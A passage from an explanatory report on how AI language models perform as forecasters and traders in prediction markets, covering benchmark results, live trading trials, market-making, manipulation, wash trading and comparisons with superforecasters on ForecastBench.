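| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.805 ± 0.040 |

The second row shows the result for a bettor whose forecast is the market price. This bettor has no reason to prefer Yes or No, so the betting rule breaks the tie by buying Yes. It got back 90 cents per dollar, so a model that got back 90 cents did no worse than a bettor with no opinion. Only Llama 4 Scout's payout differs from the market's by clearly more than luck would explain.

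Long shots make returns noisier. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes a bet by OpenAI's o3-mini, which gave Toronto FC a 30% chance of winning a match when the market price was 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid nine times the stake, enough to cover eight losing bets of the same size.

The leaderboard has since changed. *Prediction Market Betting*, a page on the website of Lightning Rod, which trains forecasting models, puts the company's own Foresight V3 first on the live overall leaderboard, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. This is a vendor's claim about rival models from around the start of 2026, and the page gives no trading returns for the leaderboard.

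*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced proper betting, provides better evidence on newer models. It simulated returns for 12 models using their forecasts from Prophet Arena. Claude Opus 4.6 returned 17.5% (standard error 7.2) and Gemini 3 returned 14.2% (standard error 8.8), while the other ten lost between 4% and 13%. These results are all somewhat inflated, because the paper reports each model under whichever version of proper betting gave it the best result.

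The backtest of 18 newer entries allows a fairer comparison with the 2025 results. With equal bets on every market, the rule closest to Prophet Arena's, the five entries that beat the market's Brier score made between 2% and 9%. All 23 models in the 2025 results lost money. Claude Opus 4.1, which isn't in the table above, lost the least, at about 2%, and GPT-5 lost about 6%. This looks like progress, although both sets of results assume that the bettor can always trade at the quoted price.

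### A $200 account on Kalshi

Gu and colleagues also tried proper betting with real money, for 26 days in April and May 2026. They used Gemini 3 Pro, which had lost 30.5% in Prediction Arena. Every two hours, the model estimated probabilities for markets due to close in 2 to 14 days, and a program then adjusted the account's holdings to the sizes that proper betting prescribes. The program placed buy orders at the current ask and cancelled whatever was unfilled by the next round. Gu and colleagues excluded markets on whether someone would say a particular word, because models had done badly on those in earlier data.

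The account grew from $200 to $360.67, a return of 80.3% after $26.31 in fees. The program placed 396 orders in 129 markets, and 236 of them were filled. Although the filled orders averaged only 11 contracts, about two in five orders went unfilled because no one sold in time.

One successful trade concerned whether the US president would sign an executive order between 19 and 25 April. Many news stories covered an order on treatments for mental illness, and Yes cost 66 cents. Gemini 3 Pro cut its estimated probability of Yes to 31% because the president had signed that order on 18 April, a day too early to count. The program bought No at 37 cents, sold some of it as the price rose and held the rest until the market settled as No. The trade made $19.23, or 12% of the account's total profit.

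Still, a few trades made most of the money. Without the three best and three worst, the return was 24.2%. If that is also a percentage of the original $200, those six trades made about $112 of the $161 profit. Excluding them is a harsh test for a strategy that relies on occasional large wins, but it shows how much slightly different luck could have changed the month's return.

Gu and colleagues report an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.35, with a 90% interval from 0.90 to 6.12. The standard formula from the last section gives a wider 90% interval, from about −2.9 to 9.6. It includes zero, so unlike the reported interval, it doesn't suggest that the profit was more than luck. They annualize by multiplying the daily ratio by the square root of 365, so an annual ratio of 3.35 is a daily ratio of 0.175. With 26 daily returns, the standard error of the daily ratio is 0.198.

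It isn't clear why the published interval is so much narrower, because Gu and colleagues don't say how they calculated it. They repeatedly resampled the events for the backtest and may have done something similar here. The standard formula assumes normally distributed returns, whereas a few very good days would justify a narrower interval. But even if the account had made its whole profit on one day, Mertens's correction would leave the interval wider than the published one. If the daily ratio really is 0.175, showing a profit by the standard used in the last section would take about 200 days of trading.

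The pilot shows that a small account can make a profit over a month after real spreads and fees, but it isn't good evidence that the strategy will keep working. One of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm, but Gu and colleagues are open about the pilot's limits and say they weren't trying to establish a statistically reliable advantage.

Gemini 3 Pro lost nearly a third of its money in one Kalshi trial and gained 80% in another. The trials covered different months and markets, and a program chose the bet sizes in the second. A model's trading results therefore depend partly on the system around it.

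### Good guesses and oversized bets

A game run by the investment firm Elm Wealth separates bet sizing from prediction unusually well. In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026), four models each started with an imaginary $1 million and saw the text of a Wall Street Journal front page one day early, with any mention of market moves removed. They bet on whether US shares and 30-year government bonds would rise or fall, and could use leverage to bet several times their wealth. The game covered 15 days, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, and each model played it ten times.

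Gemini 2.5 Flash had a Sharpe ratio of 0.02 per day and finished with $492,357 on average. It gained 1% on an average day, but its bets averaged more than 11 times its wealth on shares and about the same on bonds, so its daily returns had a standard deviation of 38.5%. Wealth compounds at roughly the average return minus half the variance, which for Gemini is 0.01 − 0.385²/2, or about −6.4% a day. Elm Wealth calculates that the same guesses with bets one tenth the size would have left it with $1.005 million.

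The firm then ran stronger versions of three of the models, told all four to "read" its book on bet sizing, and had them play again.

| Model | Sharpe ratio before | Final wealth before | Sharpe ratio after | Final wealth after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 0.50 | $3.34 million | 0.47 | $1.37 million |
| ChatGPT | 0.34 | $2.76 million | 0.32 | $1.20 million |
| Gemini | 0.16 | $0.53 million | 0.22 | $1.30 million |
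| Grok (standard version) | 0.12 | $0.97 million | 0.14 | $1.12 million |

Ranking these models by profit mostly measured how much they bet. Their Sharpe ratios barely changed, so they were guessing about as well as before. But Claude's profit fell by 84%, and Gemini went from a large loss to second place, ahead of ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT still guessed better.

All four models explained the Kelly rule correctly when Elm Wealth gave them a game of betting on a biased coin, but they didn't apply it to shares and bonds.

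The game is weaker evidence about which model predicts best. Ten rounds on the same 15 days don't amount to 150 independent days, and the standard error of a daily Sharpe ratio over 15 days is about 0.26. The dates also fall within the period the models' training data covers. Elm Wealth told the models not to use market data and checked the reasoning of all except Grok, but partial recall of a market crash could still influence a model.

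### Shares, currencies and cryptocurrency

Trials outside prediction markets have produced similar losses and equally unstable rankings. In the first of the start-up Nof1's Alpha Arena contests, which began on 17 October 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money. Nine days in, DeepSeek and Qwen were in profit, while GPT-5 and Gemini had lost between 30% and 60%, according to techntrek's blog post *When AI Trades with Real Money* (2025).

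Nof1 later gave eight models $10,000 each in four two-week contests on US technology shares. The models together lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in a contest where it could see how its rivals were doing. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions.

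The same article cites Flat Circle, a blog about AI, which tallied the results of 11 trading contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. One profitable model in a contest proves very little, because if eight models each have an independent 19% chance of a profit, the rate in the share-trading contests, at least one will make money 81% of the time.

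The University of Hong Kong's business school ran a newer trial, *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). Ten models each started with $100,000 in April 2026 and traded for six weeks, mainly in currencies, using live prices. It is unclear from the press release whether the money was real. Returns ranged from +9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek. Kimi and Seed also made money, GPT and GLM roughly broke even, and Claude and MiniMax lost money. The release is inconsistent about which model had the strongest return, listing Qwen in one place and Kimi in another.

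Luck could produce a spread this large, although HKU Business School takes it as a sign that the models differ in trading ability. If each account's value typically moved by 1.5% a day, which is plausible with leverage, the best and worst of ten independent traders with no skill would end up about 25 percentage points apart after 30 trading days. That is the gap between Qwen and DeepSeek. An older DeepSeek model had been one of the two early leaders in the cryptocurrency contest.

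Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that language models can't make money without a sophisticated system around them. His company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells tools for building such systems, but the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's two Kalshi results gives it some support.

### The founders' accounts

Some developers report much better results. In the July 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes meeting a founder of Preseen, whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one built so that its value doesn't depend on whether the whole market rises or falls. It also claimed similar margins on Kalshi and Polymarket. Alexander believes both claims but notes that the stock result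 could be luck.

Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000. Someone with no advantage who bets at fair prices has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever doing that, however much they stake on each bet, because fair bets leave bettors' average wealth unchanged. But if tens of thousands of people tried, one of them might well succeed by luck, and a writer would hear about that person rather than the others.

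Skill could produce such growth too. By the Kelly identity, the bettor's log score would have to beat the market's by a total of about 11. A bettor who correctly estimates a probability of 0.60 when the price is 0.50 gains an average of 0.02 per bet and would need about 550 bets. Vaticinus measured an average gain of 0.0012 for language models, which would require more than 9,000 bets. Alexander writes that AI traders can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so either number of bets might be possible in seven months while the account was small.

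The last part of the gain is harder to explain because, in Alexander's account, a trader can put only a few thousand dollars into a typical mispriced market before the price corrects. A stake of $3,000 with an expected return of 20% earns $600, so the second million would take about 1,700 such bets. Consistent with this limit, the founder said no when Alexander asked whether the AI could repeat its results over another seven months, explaining that it had already taken the easiest profits on Kalshi and that rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

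The public trials probably understate what AI models can earn as traders, and the founders' stories probably overstate it. Contests mostly test general-purpose models with simple tools, and a developer with a profitable system has little reason to enter one. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". Founders who talk about their results are usually looking for customers or investors, and those who lost their $35 don't get written about.

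Preseen could support its claim by letting an outside auditor see its Kalshi statements, with every deposit, withdrawal, trade and fee. Deposits matter most because the $35 may have been only the first of several. The auditor would also need a list of every other account and trading program the company ran during those months, including any that failed. To show that the money came from forecasting, Preseen would have to give the auditor the probabilities its AI produced before each trade, with reliable timestamps, to score against the prices at the time. FutureSearch would need to publish the amount invested, its leverage and its daily returns from a fixed starting date. If its portfolio's annual volatility were 15%, about one in 20 unskilled managers with equally volatile portfolios would beat the market by 25 percentage points in a year.

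## Can a trader profit from a weak market without forecasting well?

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.60, and the order book offers 100 Yes contracts at 0.50, 100 at 0.56 and 100 at 0.62. The expected profit per contract is 10 cents at 0.50 and 4 cents at 0.56, but at 0.62 a trader loses 2 cents on average. A trader does best by buying the 200 cheapest contracts, for an expected profit of $14. A simulation that fills an order for 10,000 contracts at 0.50 records an expected profit of $1,000.

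So a thin market limits what even a perfect forecaster can earn, while a careless simulation lets profits grow with the size of the order. The limit also hides differences between forecasters. If each forecaster buys every contract priced below their forecast, one who says 0.57 earns the same $14 as one who says 0.60. One who says 0.90 buys all 300 contracts and still earns $12.

Real order books also spread their contracts over many prices. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach examined 546 Polymarket markets. In the median market, the best price held only 13.7% of the contracts available at the ten best prices.

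### Replaying real order books

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) avoids the error by replaying recordings of Kalshi's order books. An order to trade immediately has to match offers in the recorded book at that moment. A limit order joins the queue behind the contracts waiting at its price. The simulator also charges fees, which for an immediate trade are 7% × price × (1 − price) per contract, or 1.75 cents at a price of 0.50. These fees would cut the $14 in the example to about $10.50. The fee is a quarter as much for limit orders that wait in the book. The simulator values every remaining contract at its settlement value, so an agent can't finish ahead on paper gains.

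The first release covers four events from January 2026: one on the price of Bitcoin, one on the temperature in New York and two on American football. Arora and Malpani gave three traders $1,000 for each event. One was GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model from 2025, and one traded at random. The third followed the Bollinger bands rule, buying when a price fell far below its recent average and selling when it rose far above it.

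| Trader | Contracts traded | Profit | Profit per contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −5.3 cents |
| Random trades | 83 | −$5.13 | −6.2 cents |
| Bollinger bands | 714 | +$66.68 | +9.3 cents |

The language model lost about 20 times as much as the random trader, but mainly because it traded 25 times as many contracts. The only trader to make money used no information about the events. Nearly all of its profit came from the Bitcoin event, so it may have been lucky.

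A replay still overstates the profit from large orders, because the recorded traders can't react to them. If an agent bought 200 contracts from the example's order book, real traders might raise their prices or withdraw their offers.

### Earning the spread

A trader can make money from an order book without any opinion about the event. If the best bid is 0.34 and the best ask is 0.40, it can bid 0.35 and offer to sell at 0.39. If other traders accept both, it earns 4 cents whatever the outcome. Traders who do this are called market makers, and their main risk is that only one side trades, perhaps because the person accepting it knows something they don't.

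Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that makers usually hold their contracts until settlement instead of closing both sides. On questions about a single company or person, makers won on 63.4% of contracts. They gained 16 cents when they won and lost 23 cents when they lost, so their average profit was 1.9 cents per contract. On questions about broad quantities, such as inflation or a share index, they averaged 0.8 cents.

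The spread covers only part of what makers lose to better-informed traders. The rest of their income comes from a bias among the people who accept their offers, who buy too much Yes in markets that mostly settle as No. On single-name questions, Yes contracts cost more than they were worth at every price level. A maker who sells to these people needs to know about this bias but nothing about the particular company or person.

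Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that selling Yes alone would have earned $9.9 million across 14,988 settled markets, compared with $4.6 million for trading on both sides. But the results varied more than three times as much from market to market, and every market in the worst fifth settled as Yes. That risk may explain why nobody removes the bias by selling Yes everywhere. The maker's purchases of Yes lose money overall, but they make money in the markets where selling Yes loses money.

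Bettors also overpay for long shots, a bias researchers have known about since the 1970s. If contracts that cost 0.05 pay out 3% of the time, buying No at 0.95 earns 2 cents on average. A forecaster who says 3% whenever the price is 0.05 also beats the market's Brier score, but by only 0.0004 per question. Detecting that lead would take about 1,800 questions, by the earlier formula for telling skill from luck.

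### Acting first

When a government publishes an inflation figure, traders' earlier offers stay in the order book until someone cancels them. A program that reads the figure first may be able to pay 60 cents for contracts that are now certain to pay a dollar. It profits because it is fast, even if it could not have forecast the figure.

A trader can exploit some pricing errors without any news. If Yes and No each cost $0.48, a trader can buy both for $0.96 and collect a dollar whatever the outcome. Gu and colleagues show that a version of proper betting covers this case and earns the same amount whatever the true probability is. According to Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, most automated trading relies on inconsistencies of this kind, including price differences between Kalshi and Polymarket. Craig (2025) reports on a study of 86 million Polymarket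 bets that found nearly $40 million in risk-free profits, of which the three most successful accounts made $4.2 million.

Jia and Sun point out that rankings by past profit or win rate can't reliably separate this kind of trading from skill. Scoring a probability recorded before each trade would separate them, because a trader who buys both Yes and No has no forecast that explains the profit.

### Execution or information?

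Joshua Della Vedova, a business professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *Who Profits from Prediction Markets? Execution, not Information* (2026) that getting a good price matters more than picking the right side. The paper covers 222 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to February 2026 and compares five types of trader, which LeCompte lists in *Prediction Versus Execution*.

| Type | Accounts | Definition |
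| --- | --- | --- |
| Bot | 73,935 | Over 50 trades a day, or over 1,000 in total |
| Sophisticated | 64,913 | Over $10,000 of volume, in varied markets, on more than 30 days |
| Active retail | 1,305,716 | 10 to 1,000 trades |
| Casual | 421,983 | 2 to 9 trades |
| One-shot | 114,861 | 1 trade |

Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reports that bots picked the winning side 49.9% of the time and made $133 million, while retail traders picked it 51.3% of the time and lost money. Bots were the only type of trader to profit as a group. On average, they entered a market more than eight days before it settled, compared with about three days for casual traders. This timing accounted for roughly 70% of their advantage, and the rest came from earning the spread and placing orders better. Among human traders, how often they picked winners was almost unrelated to how good their prices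 were.

The accuracy result is less puzzling than it looks, because accuracy here is only the share of winners picked, and anyone can raise that by buying favourites at high prices.

The paper's title also overstates its results. A trader who buys at 0.50 before good news lifts the price to 0.85 may have placed the order well or may have foreseen the news. Della Vedova's method counts the low purchase price as good execution in both cases. A good forecaster would also buy early, so the timing result can't show that the bots knew nothing about the events. The evidence that the bots earned the spread is more convincing, and it agrees with a larger pattern on Polymarket. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million trades there and found that successful traders posted limit orders, while unsuccessful ones accepted other people's offers.

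In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, the Bloomberg journalists Silverman, Popper and Patino applied Della Vedova's definition of a bot to accounts active since the start of 2025. Bots made $131 million as a group, but most individual bots lost money, and 823 accounts that each made over $100,000 took most of the gains.

### Inside information and settlement rules

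In February 2026, Kalshi users traded 888,006 contracts in a week on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Bartlett and O'Hara cite a Wall Street Journal report that Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a University of Miami fraternity event. Fraternity members bought No, and the price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30. The market settled as No.

The fraternity members would have done well on a Brier score too, since they had good reason to give Yes a low probability. But their success doesn't show how well they would forecast next month's inflation figure. The same is true of a Google engineer who, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, used confidential search data to make more than $1 million. The blog contrasts the engineer with a 21-year-old who stood outside the Super Bowl stadium, timed rehearsals of the national anthem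 with a stopwatch and reportedly made over $50,000. A forecaster can use the skill of finding such evidence again.

Other traders can sometimes detect inside information from the orders. Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading into blocks of $500 and measured how one-sided the previous 20 blocks had been. For single-name questions with prices between 30 and 70 cents, makers earned an average of $41 per block after the most balanced trading and lost $12 after the most one-sided. On broad questions the measure predicted nothing, probably because one-sided buying of a Bitcoin contract mostly reflects recent changes in Bitcoin's price. A benchmark can limit the influence of insiders by reporting results on single-name questions separately.

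A trader can also beat a market by reading its settlement rules closely, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the executive order in Gu and colleagues' live trial. This is legitimate forecasting, since both profit and scores depend on how the question settles. But it is a different skill from predicting what the president will do, and a model could be good at only one of them.

Some traders try to change what happens instead of predicting it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a trader who pushes the asset price that determines a contract's outcome.

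### Inflating an account

A trader can make its account look better by moving the price a grader uses to value its holdings. Suppose it holds 1,000 Yes contracts. The best bid is 0.28, and 50 contracts are for sale at 0.32 and more at 0.46. If the grader uses the midpoint, 0.30, the holding is worth $300. The trader buys the 50 contracts at 0.32 for $16, which raises the midpoint to 0.37. The holding is now valued at $388.50, so after subtracting the $16 it spent, the trader seems to have made $72.50.

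Valuing contracts at the bid removes this gain. The holding rises by $14, from $280 to $294, but the trader spent $16. The trader could still use a second account to bid 0.40 for ten contracts, at a cost of at most $4. A grader who multiplies the whole holding by the best bid would then value it at $420. The grader can avoid this by calculating what the trader would get by selling everything into the existing bids, so that only ten contracts count at 0.40.

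Counting only settled contracts avoids the problem but can overstate profit. Many contracts are bets on whether something will happen by a deadline. They can settle as Yes on any day before then, but usually settle as No only when the deadline passes. Suppose a trader pays a fair price of $0.20 for one contract on each of 100 events that may happen by December. By June, ten have happened and the trader has a settled profit of $8. The other 90 contracts cost $18 and don't yet count, although most will end up worthless. The grader should therefore wait until every contract bought in a given period has settled.

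### Can a trader hold a price in the wrong place?

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulation can make prices more accurate. In its model, one trader wants the price to be near a target for reasons unrelated to profit. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and allow for it, so the average doesn't affect the price. Greater uncertainty about the target gives informed traders more to gain from correcting the price, which can improve accuracy. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* compares manipulators to traders who buy and sell for no good reason, which lets better-informed traders profit.

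The argument depends on somebody finding it worthwhile to correct the price. If a manipulator moves a price from an accurate 0.50 to 0.55 and offers to buy only 100 contracts there, a trader who sells them can expect to make $5 before fees. Fees at the rate Arora and Malpani use would take about $1.70 of that. The trader also has to research the question and may have to leave money in the market for months. Few people will make this trade in a thin market that settles far in the future.

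A second weakness is that traders may learn from a false price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) included this possibility in their model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* and tested it on the play-money site Manifold. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In the first group they bought enough Yes to raise the price by 5 points, in the second they bought enough No to lower it by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. The purchases opened a 10-point gap between the first two groups' prices. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

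Prices recovered faster in markets that had more trading on the day before the purchase. After a week, the gap was 4.9 points in those markets and 8.1 points in the others. Prices also seemed to recover faster when Metaculus had the same question, so that traders could consult another forecast, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level. A follow-up experiment gave broadly similar results in markets with a currency that users could exchange for dollars.

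The markets were small, with 27 traders on average when Rasooly and Rozzi made their purchases, and they left out any whose prices would have been expensive to move. The results therefore apply better to obscure questions than to a presidential election. Tsang and Yang (2026) found that in Polymarket's 2024 election market, the price impact of a given amount of trading fell more than tenfold over ten months as volume grew.

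Even a large market's price could be distorted if one trader is rich enough and the others follow the price. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates this case. It notes that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets that strictly limited each trader's position, so it may not apply where one person can bet millions.

### An easy opponent for a score

A bad market price also makes it easier for a forecaster who never trades to outscore the market. Suppose news has raised the true probability to 0.80, but nobody has traded since and the price is still 0.50. A forecaster who says 0.75 has an expected Brier score 0.0875 better than the market's. If the price had moved to 0.79, the same forecast would be 0.0024 worse. In a benchmark where 5% of the questions have the stale price and the rest have the updated one, the forecaster appears to beat the market by 0.002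 on average, although it is worse than the market on 19 questions out of 20.

Profit limits the damage from stale prices in one respect, because a trader can earn only as much as the old offers allow, perhaps a few dollars. A score counts the question in full even if only one contract was for sale. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds that the quality of trading in a market strongly predicts the accuracy of its forecasts, so the problem affects more than a few odd cases.

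Manipulated prices cause the same error. If someone has pushed a price 5 points away from an accurate level, a forecaster who states the accurate level gets an unearned expected gap of 0.0025. An entrant could even push the price just before the benchmark records it. Recording the average price over several hours makes this more expensive. The benchmark should also collect the forecast and the price at the same time, and drop markets that have a wide spread or no recent trades.

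To keep both grades reliable, the list of questions should be fixed before the model sees any prices. A model that chooses its own questions can look for stale prices and skip everything else, which may be a good way to make money but reveals little about how well it forecasts ordinary questions. A fixed list removes the reward for finding weak markets, so measuring that skill requires a separate test.

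### Fake volume

Many benchmarks also set a minimum trading volume, on the theory that busy markets have better prices. But traders can create volume by wash trading, in which colluding accounts trade with each other without changing anyone's overall position. Some do it in the hope of a reward. Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that it would give users a new cryptocurrency, and traders expected each user's share to depend on past activity.

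*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for accounts that keep closing their positions and trade mainly with other accounts that do the same. Each account starts with a score for how often it closes its positions. The method repeatedly averages that score with the scores of the account's trading partners until the scores converge. Trades between two high-scoring accounts count as probable wash trades.

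By this method, nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025 looked like wash trading. The share was 45% in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. Across all markets, the weekly share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back to about 20% in October.

Other estimates are lower. *Whether Is Not When* uses the same method on markets about when events will happen and flags 13.8% of the shares traded. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* reports a share of 0.97% in the median market, but its simpler rule misses schemes that involve several accounts, so the paper treats the figure as a lower bound. Nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check these estimates against.

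Wash trading does little to inflate profits. Sirolly and colleagues found that groups of wash traders typically lost money, because outsiders sometimes accepted offers meant for a partner. It harms a benchmark by letting thin markets pass the volume test. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) guards against wash trading by excluding buyers who deal mostly with one or two counterparties. Instead of using volume, a benchmark could measure how far an order for, say, $500 would move the price, since an offer that anyone can accept is harder to fake than a past trade.

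### Who else is trading?

Before fees, one trader's profit is another's loss. The blog post *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money”* (2024) argues that well-informed traders take part because they can profit from less informed ones. If too few poorly informed people trade, those profits won't cover the fees. A trader's return therefore depends partly on its opponents.

Those opponents differ greatly. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups Kalshi's election traders by how often they traded and reports their returns after fees, as a percentage of the dollars traded.

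| Number of trades | Share of traders | Share of volume | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

An AI model that lost 2% here would have done better than most traders, but worse than the traders who accounted for most of the money. The table also shows that there is little to win from occasional traders. Those with 100 trades or fewer made up 95% of the traders but lost only about 70 cents for every $100 of total volume.

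Silverman and colleagues counted over 100,000 Polymarket accounts that had lost at least $1,000 since the start of 2025, almost twice as many as had gained that much. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* estimates that retail users who accepted other people's offers on Kalshi lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026.

It is hard to predict whether AI agents run by ordinary people will make these markets harder or easier to beat. Good agents would correct prices, leaving less profit for other forecasters. Suppose a forecaster knows that the true probability is 0.60. When the price is 0.50, the forecaster earns about 8 cents per contract after Kalshi's fee. If AI agents raise the price to 0.58, the same forecast earns 0.3 cents. Bad agents would make the markets easier to beat. GPT-4.1 nano lost 5 cents per contract in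 the replayed markets, and if a thousand people ran similar agents, their losses would be a new source of profit for other traders.

Account records can't yet answer this question, because Della Vedova identifies bots by counting trades, which doesn't distinguish a language model from a simple script. On Kalshi's single-name questions, Bartlett and O'Hara found that the people accepting offers chose the losing side more often as the exchange grew, although Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* argues that more bettors make markets more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, the people accepting offers did about as well as if they had chosen Yes or No at random. By early 2026, the people making offers were winning 10 to 18 percentage points more often than they would have against random choices.

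Returns from different years are therefore poor evidence that models have improved. Running an unchanged older model alongside each new one would help. Both would face the same opponents, and a change in the older model's return would show how much the market had changed.

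## What does a ranking against human forecasters show?

A ranking against human forecasters involves no trading, so a thin order book or an oversized bet can't distort it. Its meaning depends on which people the AI is compared with and whether they answered the same questions. Of the two main rankings, ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters who answered different questions in 2024, while the forecasting site Metaculus gives bots and professionals it selects the same questions in the same months.

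### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) began by comparing 17 language models with superforecasters and members of the public. In July 2024, the two human groups answered 200 questions from a larger set that the models also answered, and the paper took each group's median forecast on each question. The superforecaster median beat the best model (p < 0.001). The best models did about as well as the public median, which came from people with little or no forecasting experience.

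Since then, AI systems have answered new questions every two weeks, but the superforecasters have answered none. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe a different adjustment for each of the benchmark's two kinds of question.

Market questions come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and the Brier score of the market price or crowd forecast measures their difficulty. The adjusted score is therefore the score gap with its sign reversed. If superforecasters score 0.08 on questions where the market scored 0.10, and an AI scores 0.06 on easier questions where the market scored 0.07, the superforecasters rank higher because they beat the market by 0.02 and the AI beat it by 0.01.

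Dataset questions come from published figures, such as share prices or counts of riots, and have no market price. ForecastBench treats each score on them as a forecaster effect plus a question effect, and estimates all the effects together. Models that answered both older and newer questions make it possible to compare forecasters who answered at different times. If model A was 0.03 behind the superforecasters in 2024, and model B beats A by 0.02 on later questions, the method puts B 0.01 behind the superforecasters.

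That is right only if A would still have been 0.03 behind on the later questions. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so A might have been 0.05 behind by then, which would put B 0.03 behind. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, notes that ForecastBench leaves models out of the difficulty estimates more than a year after their training data ends. This limits the problem, but a 2026 model can then be compared with the superforecasters only through several other models, and each step adds error.

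### How close are the models?

ForecastBench's overall score is the average of the scores on its two kinds of question. In October 2025, the superforecasters led GPT-4.5, the best model, by 0.02. The public median had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected AI to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

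| Date | Measure | Superforecaster median | Leading AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Brier score, all questions | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | Brier score, all questions | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| April 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 75.6 | 76.6 |

ForecastBench adopted the Brier Index in March 2026. The index runs from 0 to 100%, and higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 1 minus the square root of the Brier score. The index would be improper if applied to a single forecast, because it would depend on the distance between forecast and outcome, and a forecaster minimises the expected distance by saying 0 or 1. ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging over hundreds of questions, so the ranking is the same as with the Brier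 score and forecasters have almost no incentive to exaggerate.

The April figures come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* and the August ones from Dominus. The superforecasters seem to have got worse between April and August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. ForecastBench adds the market's average Brier score on all its questions to the adjusted score before taking the square root. Dominus found that this average rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions settled, which lowered the superforecasters' index by 4.7 points. Index values from different months therefore can't be compared.

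In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the leading AI systems were less accurate than the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would do at least this badly against them by chance 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

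These p-values don't show that the systems are equal to the superforecasters, since a test with too little data will also fail to find a real difference. On market questions, where Cassi AI's system became the first named AI to rank above the superforecasters, the human score is based on only 57 settled questions. The two halves of the benchmark have equal weight, so each of those questions counts about nine times as much as one of the superforecasters' 521 dataset questions.

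Dominus reports that the superforecasters beat the market price by 0.017 on Brier score and that Cassi AI's system beat it by 0.022. Judging by the printed intervals, the difference between these leads has a standard error of about 0.012, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0.029 in the AI's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. A human lead of 0.020 would be as large as the superforecasters' overall lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025.

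The market adjustment also measures the superforecasters' lead against market prices from July 2024 and the AI's lead against prices from 2026. If markets became more accurate between those dates, the AI had the harder task. The 57 questions given to the humans were also harder than usual for the market, which scored 0.100 on them. Dominus found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market on questions where the market is uncertain, but correcting for this changed the superforecasters' result by only 0.0006.

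### Is the human baseline out of date?

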